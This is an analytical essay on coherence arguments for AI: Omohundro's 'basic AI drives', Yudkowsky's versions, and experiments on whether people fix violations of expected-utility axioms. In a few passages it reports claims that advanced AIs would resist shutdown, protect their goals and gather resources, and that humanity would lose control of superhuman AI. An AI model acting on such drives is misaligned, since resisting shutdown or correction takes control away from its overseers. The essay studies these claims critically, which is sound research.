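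The bird has a flaw that natural selection left unrepaired, but it isn't obviously incoherent. It wanted rivals out of its territory and believed that it was looking at one. Given that belief, each attack made sense. The bird needed a more accurate belief, but its preferences could have satisfied all four axioms. Omohundro also judged the bird partly by its offspring, although his definition of a vulnerability refers to the agent's own values. His vulnerabilities therefore include much besides violations of the axioms, and a system trying to remove its vulnerabilities might spend most of its effort on things other than coherence.

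The forecast depends heavily on the system looking ahead. Any environment presents only a tiny fraction of the lotteries that the axioms cover, so a process that repairs only what has already gone wrong could run for a very long time and leave most violations in place. In the March 2008 talk, Omohundro extended the point to markets. Competitors profit by finding an agent's irrationalities and taking its money, but this pushes the agent to fix only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would consider "all possible vulnerabilities" and would have an incentive to eliminate them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

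That last condition weakens the claim considerably. Searching every possible gamble for a possible loss takes computing time, and a system that avoids waste would stop long before it finished. Omohundro described full rationality as a limit that systems might approach, and he did not estimate how fast. He then made it a premise about all of them, proceeding "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", and argued that they would protect their utility functions, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, is a little more careful. In it he calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

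His claim applied to any design because he thought nearly every goal gives a system a reason to improve itself. A better algorithm improves everything the system does later. If programmers forbade it to change its own code, it might build another program to run the changed computation. Before changing itself, it would try to clarify its goals, because a small mistake could make its future versions work against them. For example, a chess program that also plays checkers has to settle how much each game matters, and a utility function is one way to write that down.

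However, Omohundro defined an intelligent system in that talk as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Suppose there is a single goal, which the system either achieves or doesn't. Give success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. If an action succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so a system that always takes the action most likely to succeed is already maximizing expected utility, before any self-improvement. The argument has something left to prove only about systems with several goals, with goals that come in degrees, or with no settled goals at all. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar difficulty. Omohundro seems to assume an AI that is already rational enough to start correcting itself, and it isn't clear that every AI system is.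 The post's example is supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples.

Omohundro also drew conclusions that the argument from avoidable losses doesn't support. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) he called it an amazing result that "a certain form of reasoning is necessary" for an agent to be effective, and in March 2008 he said that it was critical for a system to represent its utility function explicitly. But a bookmaker can take money only from an agent that accepts the wrong bets, so an agent whose habits happen to produce the right choices loses nothing, even if it stores no utility function. Omohundro's better reason for an explicit utility function is that a system about to rewrite itself needs a clear record of what to preserve. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

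### Yudkowsky's weaker conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the argument in a 2015 article for the reference site Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. In his version of Omohundro's circular trip, the agent takes three taxi rides at $50 each and ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less. Yudkowsky noted that calling this a loss assumes that the agent's preference for money is consistent, even though its preferences among cities are not.

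He did the same for Allais's gambles, with simpler numbers. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. The first implies that going from nothing to $1 million adds more than nine times as much utility as going from $1 million to $5 million, and the second implies that it adds less than nine times as much.

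Now suppose two ten-sided dice decide the gamble with the small chances, and a switch determines which prize the agent is playing for. Neither prize pays out unless the first die shows a 9. The switch starts at the 10% chance of $1 million, and the agent pays a penny to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die shows a 9, then with the second die still to roll, the agent faces a certain $1 million on one setting and a 90% chance of $5 million on the other, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. If the first die shows anything else, the agent wins nothing on either setting and has lost the first penny. Either way, the agent has less money than if it had left the switch alone. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that foresaw the second offer would pay the first penny.

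Many things could stop such behavior. An agent with shifting and conflicting desires may still notice that it is wasting money. Its programmers may notice, or a training process may reward the behavior less than the alternatives. Yudkowsky thought an advanced agent would presumably discover the theorems as well, but his argument requires only that something respond to the losses in particular cases, even if nobody judges the behavior irrational.

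No agent with limited computing power can be perfectly coherent, so he did not conclude that advanced agents will satisfy the axioms. Suppose A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. When asked about A alone, the agent may think it improbable. When asked whether A and B are both true, the agent may see how the proof would go and give a higher probability, although A and B can't be more probable together than A is alone. An observer could notice this inconsistency even if the agent never held both opinions at once.

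Yudkowsky considered two weaker conclusions. The first is that there may be some form of rationality suited to limited agents, which advanced agents will follow strictly, but he admitted that an account of it was largely missing. He therefore preferred to base any practical implications on the second, that people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation in advance. The agent has the resources to foresee any violation simple enough for people to foresee, and a violation large enough for people to care about does enough damage to be worth removing.

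This resembles a common view of the stock market, that many prices are wrong but hardly anyone can say which ones. It is a more modest claim than Omohundro's, and whether it is true depends on the observers as well as the agent. Yudkowsky saw that his argument also needed the assumption that people who can't predict a violation should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He knew of no relevant case in which this fails, but allowed that there might be one. The assumption seems right for predictions about a single choice, since a forecaster with no idea which way an agent will err can hardly do better than to assume it won't. It is much less safe when a conclusion depends on there being no violations at all, because people may be unable to predict where violations will occur and still have good reason to expect some.

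Yudkowsky listed several exceptions to the argument. Some incoherences may do so little damage that removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power. A training process might produce a very capable agent but reliably fail to remove some kind of incoherence, though the agent would also have to leave it in place when modifying itself. He thought it highly probable that the argument doesn't apply to at least some designs for a mind. There may be an undiscovered theory that is better than expected utility. Developers might also obtain a powerful system by running known algorithms on a great deal of computing power, and then somehow keep it from modifying itself or creating other agents.

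On a companion page he gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong and general optimization pressure. Even if the rest of his argument were certain, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it doesn't apply to the agents that matter most. It isn't clear how the condition applies to today's large neural networks. They come from fairly simple training algorithms and enormous amounts of computing power, which sounds like his exception, but training is itself an optimization pressure. He also advised developers not to let the safety of their methods depend on an advanced agent becoming coherent, unless they have further safeguards.

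### The argument in premises

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both made the argument informally. A more explicit version has since appeared in the philosophical literature, in which the three disputed premises are called exploitability, avoidance and informativeness. That version runs as follows, with the intermediate steps filled in.

1. Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms would accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens.
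2. Avoidance: capable AI systems will not be open to any such series of trades.
3. Therefore capable AI systems will satisfy all four axioms.
4. By the representation theorem, any agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility.
5. Therefore capable AI systems will choose as if maximizing expected utility.
6. Informativeness: knowing this helps people to predict what such systems will do.

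The conclusion in line 5 follows from exploitability, avoidance and the theorem. Informativeness is not needed to derive the conclusion, but without it the conclusion would be of little use. Some critics think the conclusion is empty because a suitable utility function can be found for any behavior.

The argument is descriptive and doesn't claim that agents ought to satisfy the axioms. Exploitability is about which trades agents with certain preferences would accept, and avoidance is about how future AI systems will turn out. Someone who thinks, as Allais did, that rationality doesn't require independence could still accept both premises and expect AI systems to satisfy it.

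Avoidance is the bridge premise. The usual case for it is that exploitable systems are less competent, and that developers, competition between systems, and AI systems that help build other AI systems all push toward competence. But the argument needs avoidance to hold without exception. A system that would accept even one losing series of trades, however unlikely anyone is to offer it, may violate an axiom, and then the representation theorem doesn't apply to it. Pressure toward competence could remove nearly all the losses a system would meet in practice without making avoidance true.

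Omohundro's hedge about expense means he supports avoidance only as a limit. Yudkowsky instead claims that people couldn't name a damaging series of trades in advance. This is easier to believe, but it doesn't imply line 3, because an agent may have violations that nobody can name. Yudkowsky gets from this claim to expected utility by advising people to reason as if the agent were coherent.

### What the norm contributes on each route

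The claim that capable AI systems will avoid violating the axioms does not specify what would remove the violations. The agent could accept the axioms itself (the reflection route), its builders could use them as a specification (the design route), or the agent, a training algorithm, a developer or a competitor could respond to the waste that violations cause (the loss route).

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both rely mainly on the loss route, even when they describe an agent that reflects on itself. Omohundro's self-improving system studies itself to find what might go wrong, but its motive is to avoid losing resources. He would expect an agent to conform to independence if it knew that violations would lose it a lot of resources, even if it found the axiom unconvincing. If an agent found independence compelling but had a violation that would never lose it anything, the loss route would give no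 reason to expect a change, and Yudkowsky explicitly allows for harmless violations that nobody bothers to remove. Savage would have expected the agent to correct the violation, since he gave up his own preference for Gamble 4 with no money at stake.

On the reflection route, the norm affects an agent's behavior only if the agent accepts it. A capable reasoner that failed to see that the axioms were correct would have no reason to change, while one that accepted them would conform even if they were mistaken. The inference from "agents ought to satisfy the axioms" to "capable agents will" therefore also requires assuming that more capable reasoners are better at recognizing what rationality requires, and that they act on it.

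The design route depends in the same way on what the builders believe. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that much of artificial intelligence deals with implementing the expected utility prescription efficiently. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, writes that scientists who want to create agents capable of rational decisions must settle which decision theory to follow and how to implement it. Many have evidently settled on expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, needs to go beyond a common approach based on four theses. One of these is that rational agency can be characterized as maximizing expected utility. If that criticism persuaded enough builders, they would start building something else, which would weaken the forecast on the design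 route. It would not weaken the loss route unless it also showed that agents lose little by violating the axioms.

The loss route still assumes a little rationality. If the agent is the one removing the waste, it must prefer more of a resource to less, other things equal, and act on that preference. This requirement is much weaker than independence, and hardly anyone in the dispute over Allais's gambles would have denied it.

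The normative and predictive uses of the theory are often presented together. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) sets out to give reasons for using expected utility by default to think about good human decisions, rational agency, and sufficiently advanced AIs. A proof that circular preferences waste money is relevant to all three. It gives a person a reason to avoid such preferences, but it is evidence about what an AI system will do only to the extent that the waste would actually happen and something would respond to it.

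### An early objection

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI system could develop the drives he described without anyone programming them in. They thought he had strong evidence for this, because each step that turns a chess program into a resource-seeking utility maximizer also makes it better at chess. The strong claim is that AI systems very probably will develop the drives, which requires assumptions he had not defended.

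One of these assumptions is that vulnerability to exploitation will drive an AI to maximize expected utility. They accepted that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation, but pointed out that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, so the agent would get only part of the benefit of maximizing. Agents that could lose money in theory may not lose much in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they don't usually keep losing money to the same blatant scheme. Groups might even agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion. On this view, the pressure to satisfy the axioms is strongest where competition is fierce.

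Another of their reasons gives the agent a positive motive to stay as it is. An expected utility maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that isn't yet a maximizer, and that understands itself imperfectly, may fear that its new utility function would leave out something it values, which it would then lose forever. Anyone who revises the choice of Gambles 1 and 4 to satisfy the axioms faces a milder form of this problem, because they must give up one of two preferences. Omohundro himself expected systems to be very cautious about self-modification, because a subtle change in their goals would be a disaster by their present standards. The same caution could lead a system to keep preferences that violate the axioms.

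Armstrong and colleagues also treated human beings as possible counterexamples. If capable goal-seekers in general want to make themselves more rational, people should want to as well, yet many show no interest and a few have been hostile. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for example, warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro had cited people as evidence for his view, noting that self-improvement was an $8 billion industry. Both observations are weak evidence, because nobody can rewrite their own brain in the way Omohundro imagined, and he had said from the beginning that the theory fits people badly.

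A more cautious version of the forecast is that systems will tend toward coherence without necessarily reaching it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a "coherence force" that pushes minds in this direction, all else equal, but for all anyone knows so weakly that it often doesn't matter. Without evidence about how large the losses from incoherence are and how strongly anything responds to them, the argument from losses doesn't seem to support much more than this.

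### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that, by default, humanity will lose control of any superhuman AI it builds. They left the theorem to their online supplement. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they write that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem roughly implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. An agent is inefficient, very roughly, if it spends money for nothing or passes up free money, where "money" can stand for any resource. Like Omohundro in 2008, they treat the exploitability premise as part of the theorem.

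Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Aesop's fox, which leaps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose that a rabbit, who can jump higher, later offers to fetch the grapes for a trivial price, and the fox refuses out of pride. If the fox wanted the grapes, it is missing a bargain, and if it didn't, it wasted energy leaping for them. The fox let its failure to get the grapes affect its opinion of how they taste. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. They conclude from the theorem that, insofar as a mind does any nontrivial task very effectively, it predicts what will happen and steers toward what it prefers.

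They are more skeptical about reflection. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another part of the supplement, they argue that an AI will use its current preferences to decide how to change itself. It will want to fix bad predictions, because accurate ones serve almost any goal. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall will see that wanting them leads to more of them, and will keep the goal. By the same reasoning, an AI would adopt independence if violating it got in the way of the cheesecakes. It would do so whether or not philosophers find the axiom convincing, so this kind of reflection belongs on the loss route.

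Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that human values don't follow the simple theory. Someone who drives to the store only to buy groceries may, after a hundred trips, grow fond of the drive itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have complications too, but different ones. This is a little at odds with a forecast of tidy utility functions, although they think AIs that modify themselves for long enough will probably settle into core preferences that change little or not at all.

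The 2025 version of the argument relies mostly on competence. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that an AI "wants" something, in the book's sense, if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes and adapting when obstacles appear. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* adds that it is hard to make a smart AI that is bad at achieving its goals. Neither claim requires an AI to satisfy the independence axiom. A person who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 can know the odds exactly, want the money badly and be extremely good at getting it. Unlike the fox, this person keeps prediction and steering entirely separate, yet no utility function fits both choices.

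## Do people correct violations when these are pointed out?

According to the reflection route, a reasoner that sees its violations of the axioms will remove them. Savage predicted this of reasonable people, and people are the only reasoners on whom researchers have tested it for decades. In the usual experiment, subjects choose among gambles, then learn that some of their choices conflict with an axiom or read an argument about it, and can then choose again. After nearly sixty years the results still conflict, in large part because experiments differ in which axiom people violated and which people the experimenter counts.

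### The early experiments

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tested postulates that were essentially Savage's. He gave 38 business people a series of choices phrased as financial problems, including a variant of Allais's gambles. They then read two written answers to each problem, supposedly from other participants. One answer obeyed the axiom and gave a reason for doing so, and the other made Allais's choices and appealed to the value of certainty. Subjects wrote down which answer they thought better and why. Finally, MacCrimmon interviewed them about their choices, and during the interviews they moved toward the axioms.

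That movement is hard to interpret, because an interviewer who is checking that people understand an axiom can easily end up persuading them of it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, list guidance from the experimenter among the weaknesses of this early work, along with small samples and weak or absent incentives.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a written argument and a second round of choices. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices between Allais's gambles. Those who had violated the axiom then read an argument like Savage's, and those who had obeyed it read one like Allais's. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices. In a second experiment, 39 new subjects read and rated both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then chose as Savage would have wanted.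 Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results.

MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar gap in 1979, when they asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten of them had made choices that fitted expected utility theory on all the Allais-type gambles, but on average these ten rated the theory's rules lower than a rule that favored certainty. People can therefore obey an axiom without finding it especially convincing, so a test of the reflection route has to measure both people's choices and their opinion of the rule.

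### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, measured both and paid people according to their answers. Their main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 on average. Subjects first saw a set of rules, drawn as diagrams in which colored circles stood for unspecified gambles. For each rule, they could either have the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. Someone who accepted the transitivity rule and later chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C.

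Six of the rules were standard axioms of choice:

- Transitivity, as in the example.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Despite its name, this is a different condition from the independence axiom.
- Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third one should not reverse the preference.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing it in both with some other common part should not reverse the preference. Allais's choices violate this rule directly, since the common 89% changes from $500,000 to nothing.
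- Dominance: a gamble that gives a better chance of reaching every level of prize should win.
- Consistency: someone who chooses A over B should do so every time.

Nielsen and Rehbeck added six control rules, each the reverse of an axiom, to find out whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. The control for transitivity, for example, gave C to someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. On average, 85% of subjects accepted an axiom and about 10% accepted a control rule. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

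The subjects then chose among gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Three quarters of the people who had asked for their choices to be made according to the independence axiom violated it at least once.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the subjects each rule they had accepted next to the choices that violated it, with a neutral explanation. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. The table gives the results as percentages of violations. For comparison, the last column shows how often people who had accepted and violated the control rule changed their choices to fit it.

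| Rule | Violations | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Changed to fit the control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 0% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 44% |
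| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 20% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom by changing one or the other, they kept the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, much as Savage had said of his own violation, but they were careful not to claim this of violations in general.

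### The correction effect, axiom by axiom

The total combines axioms with different results. Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the data one axiom at a time, giving each person equal weight however many violations they had. They tested whether people corrected violations of each axiom more than violations of its control rule, since some people may follow any rule they have once accepted. People clearly did so for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives, but there was no reliable difference for the other four axioms.

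Some of these null results are less informative than others. Subjects violated the control rule for consistency only seven times and the one for branch independence only eight times, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. Branch independence, the rule that Allais's gambles test, also passes by Nielsen and Rehbeck's own statistical method. Subjects resolved 12 of its 22 violations by changing their choices to fit the rule, and none by dropping the rule.

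There is much more evidence on independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version of the experiment online with 500 people, using only that axiom and its opposite as a control rule. Participants who had accepted independence and then violated it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of 471 cases. Those who had accepted the control rule and then violated it changed their choices to fit that rule in 31% of 216 cases. Only 25% of people had accepted the control rule, compared with 75% for independence, so people could tell the two apart to some extent. But because the correction rates were the same, it is difficult to see the corrections as a response to the merits of the axiom.

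In March 2025 Bayle and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 451 new participants, this time testing independence of irrelevant alternatives. The correction effect held up, with people who had violated the axiom correcting 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control rule. But the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. Although people seem to want to follow this axiom, they left most violations uncorrected or dropped the rule.

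Anyone who ranks all the options from best to worst and always takes the highest available will satisfy both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. So the best evidence for correction concerns the requirement to choose by a ranking, which Allais and Savage never disagreed about. If reflective agents in general behaved like these subjects, we would expect them to end up with a ranking of gambles, but not necessarily one that fits the expected utility formula.

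Even that may overstate how willing people are to correct violations. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others in both its average payoff and its worst outcomes. Anyone whose choices formed a circle there was probably not paying attention, and would readily fix the mistake. People might be less willing to change circular choices that they had a reason for.

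### Arguing for the axiom

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a rule and pointed out the conflict, but didn't argue for either side. In 2024 the economists Humphrey and Kruse used Slovic and Tversky's procedure with 147 subjects recruited at the University of Osnabrück and real payments averaging about €13. Subjects made 30 choices between gambles, including a pair of Allais's type. They then saw those two problems again, with their own answers and an argument for the opposite behavior, and chose again in both. Humphrey and Kruse told them in the instructions that some economists would interpret their behavior this way but that they didn't have to agree.

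Each gamble appeared as a strip of lottery tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble the subject chose. This is very close to the table that changed Savage's mind. Even so, 41% of the subjects violated the axiom before reading any argument, and about the same proportion violated it afterward.

Many people switched even though the overall rate of violation was stable. Of the 60 people who began by violating the axiom and read Savage's argument, 32 switched to obeying it. Of the 87 who began by obeying it and read Allais's argument, 33 switched to violating it, 31 of them in the way Allais recommended. These switches nearly canceled out, but the violations became much more systematic. Afterward, 50 people made Allais's pair of choices and only 11 made the reverse pair, for which nobody had offered an argument.

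Humphrey and Kruse took this as support for Allais. It does show that explaining the axiom doesn't make violations disappear, but it is less clear that Allais had the better argument. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of the people who read it, while Allais's persuaded 36%. Overall compliance stayed the same because more people had started out obeying the axiom, so more people read Allais's argument. If everyone had read only Savage's argument, compliance would presumably have gone up. However, an agent that reflects by itself has no experimenter to choose which argument it considers.

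The same authors published a follow-up in 2025, in which participants again often kept the choices that violated the axiom, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026). Other evidence suggests that people do correct violations. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people to make decisions about retirement savings, presenting the same choice sometimes as a simple gamble and sometimes as a gamble in stages. Respondents who saw both versions side by side tended to revise their answers in the direction that independence requires. They never saw the axiom, so they can't have been deferring to it, though they may have felt that their answers to two versions of one question ought to match.

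### Why the designs disagree

Herweg and colleagues investigated why Nielsen and Rehbeck's results looked so favorable to the axioms. They kept the three stages of that experiment but changed much of the rest. They tested 349 people in Bonn, who earned about €26 each, on four axioms: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence.

In the main part of their experiment, they showed 237 of the subjects the gambles in a format that let each subject see what he or she would have won by choosing differently. This can give someone who dislikes regret a reason to violate even transitivity, as three of the gambles illustrate.

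| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone choosing between X and Y may take Y, for fear of getting €5 when they could have had €14. Between Y and Z they may take Z, for fear of getting €3 instead of €9. But between Z and X they may take X, because they would hate to get €9 when they could have had €24. These choices form a cycle, yet the person can give a reason for each one. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles at lower stakes, 21 of 100 people chose in this cycle.

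After their first choices, all the subjects reviewed all their decisions about each rule, whether or not they had violated it, and could change any of them. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. Four rules and 237 subjects gave 948 cases. About 59% involved no violation, 16% were ambiguous, and the remaining quarter were clear-cut violations. Of these clear-cut violations, 70% were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

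This is nearly the reverse of what Nielsen and Rehbeck found. One possible explanation is their use of control rules. Critics had argued that an axiom looks more attractive beside absurd alternatives like these, and when Herweg and colleagues left them out, acceptance fell. It ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had found at least 82% for every axiom. But Herweg and colleagues also drew the rules in more detail, called them "choice assistants" instead of decision rules, and recruited participants in another country. Nobody has run the experiment with and without control rules while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know how much the control rules matter.

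The results depend heavily on whom a study counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, so their figures exclude people who rejected the rule at the start and might have been its most determined opponents. When Herweg and colleagues dropped such people from their own data, the intentional share fell by about thirty percentage points for every axiom, to 13% for dominance, a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and 63% for branch independence. The wider count seems more relevant to the reflection route, because the forecast is about what capable reasoners in general will do, not only those that already accept the axioms.

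Herweg and colleagues showed the remaining 112 subjects the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had. This format changed how often people violated some of the axioms. The change was largest for dominance, which 52% had violated at least once in the other formats and nobody violated in this one. But between 71% and 87% of the clear-cut violations that still occurred were intentional, depending on the axiom, so seeing the possible regret was evidently not what made people stand by their choices.

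"Intentional" may be too strong a word. As Nielsen and Rehbeck noted about their own design, people who decline to let a rule choose for them don't necessarily reject it. They may agree with the rule and expect to follow it anyway, or they may like making their own decisions. If such a person then broke the rule without understanding how, and clicked through the review without changing anything, they would count as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues reply that this can't fully explain the intentional cases, since 29% of them involved a change of mind about the rule, compared with 3% of the mistakes. That is a fair answer for the 29%. In the other cases, the subjects turned the rule down before they saw their violation and changed nothing afterward, which could mean either that they rejected the rule on principle or that they were bored.

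### Whether ability brings coherence

If people persist in their violations because they don't understand the axioms, those who reason better should persist in fewer. Slovic and Tversky had discussed the idea that the better people understand an axiom, the more readily they accept it. In a 2000 article, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West built on this "understanding/acceptance principle". They found that on many well-known reasoning problems, though not all, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, were more likely to give the answer that is correct under the standard theory. They suggested that where this pattern held, it supported the standard theory.

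Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objected that there was little evidence that anyone could successfully use the principle to choose between rival theories of rationality. His subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it", was presumably Allais's position too. *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2001) makes the more basic objection that analysis justifies a norm, not consensus, so the justification doesn't depend on who agrees. It argues that differences between people are useful mainly for showing where education might improve their decisions.

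This second objection applies to Stanovich and West's inference from what able people do to what everyone ought to do. It doesn't affect the forecast about AI, which goes in the opposite direction, from what agents ought to do to what capable ones will do. If more able reasoners do obey the axioms more, that is some reason to expect a very able reasoner to obey them, whatever justifies the axioms. But the forecaster needs evidence that more able reasoners are more likely to obey the independence axiom in particular.

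In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants ten questions from or similar to the cognitive reflection test, each with a tempting answer that a little thought shows to be wrong. They also asked eight questions to measure how well participants understood the experiment. Those who scored higher on the reflection questions were slightly more likely to accept independence at the start, but this relationship disappeared after controlling for understanding of the experiment.

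When shown their violations, 36% of participants with below-average reflection scores changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. Surprisingly, more reflective participants were, if anything, less inclined to side with Savage. People who changed their choices also tended to make their first click sooner (after 28 seconds) than people who dropped the axiom (41 seconds). Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that a quick response may indicate a strong preference. It may equally indicate that someone didn't think for long.

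Coherence also may not increase with mental complexity across species. Stanovich (2013) argued that humans are sometimes less rational than other animals. Animals largely satisfy the axioms, he argued, because the axioms are easier to satisfy with a simpler mind. In his account, people find this harder because they respond to more features of the context, care about what an act symbolizes as well as what it brings about, and evaluate their own desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want not to want it.

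The economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest shows how context can reverse a preference. Offered a bowl with one apple in it, the guest takes nothing, to avoid taking the last one. Offered a bowl with two, the guest takes an apple. If the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", adding a second apple has reversed the guest's preference between them, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A hungry animal would take an apple both times and so be consistent. The guest's choices also become consistent if "the last apple" counts as a different outcome from "an apple". But as Savage saw, this kind of repair, if taken far enough, leaves the theory unable to rule out any choices.

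However, simpler minds do not always satisfy independence. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) describes an experiment that gave humans and monkeys gambles with matching payoff structures. Both species violated the axiom over a wide range of probabilities. Some of the humans' violations correlated with the monkeys', which suggests a shared decision mechanism. These violations can't come from anything as sophisticated as a guest's manners. So Stanovich's explanation probably applies to only some human violations, and others may have much older evolutionary origins.

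### What persistence would mean in a more capable reasoner

Under Gilboa's test, people who keep a violation after hearing it explained count as rational, whether or not they understood the explanation. But a forecast about capable AI systems depends on whether they understood it. If they didn't, a better reasoner would, and might then correct the violation. If people understood the explanation and still preferred their original choices, a better reasoner could do the same.

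Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for dominance suggest that people often leave violations alone because they don't understand them or don't bother to fix them. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a gamble that gives a worse chance at every level of prize. In the study, 90% of subjects wanted the dominance rule to choose for them, which made it the most popular rule. Yet subjects left 49% of their dominance violations alone, slightly more than for independence, even with the explanation on the screen. Unless these people preferred the worse gambles on reflection, leaving a violation alone is poor evidence that someone has thought about it and approves.

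Fatigue also seems to have played a part. In a version of the experiment where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, people accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise a given axiom and 65% at their last. A machine that doesn't tire and can check every implication of a rule should do much better.

However, the 31 people in Osnabrück who switched from obeying the axiom to making Allais's choices were not being lazy, since they could have stayed in agreement with Savage by doing nothing. The more reflective online participants who dropped the axiom after looking at their violation were not being lazy either. At least some people who depart from independence appear to do so because they have thought about it and find the case for departing stronger.

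The online experiment comes closest to showing how people's reactions change as they understand more, which would be the most useful evidence. People who understood the experiment better were less likely to leave a conflict standing than to drop the axiom, but not reliably more likely to change their choices than to drop it. Each additional correct answer to the reflection questions went with about 13% lower odds of changing one's choices as opposed to dropping the axiom. These are correlations from a single online sample, and Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that they are hard to interpret. Taken at face value, they suggest that better reasoners are more likely to make their principles and choices agree, and about as likely to do so by giving up independence as by obeying it.

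Extending this to a machine also requires an assumption about what the machine cares about. People who defend Allais's choices cite the comfort of certainty or the wish to avoid regret. A system that cared about neither might never make those choices, so reflection would have nothing to correct. But if a system did care about either, perhaps because it had learned from human examples, it could understand Savage's table perfectly and still have Allais's reason to choose Gambles 1 and 4.

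## Does breaking the axioms lead to a sure loss?

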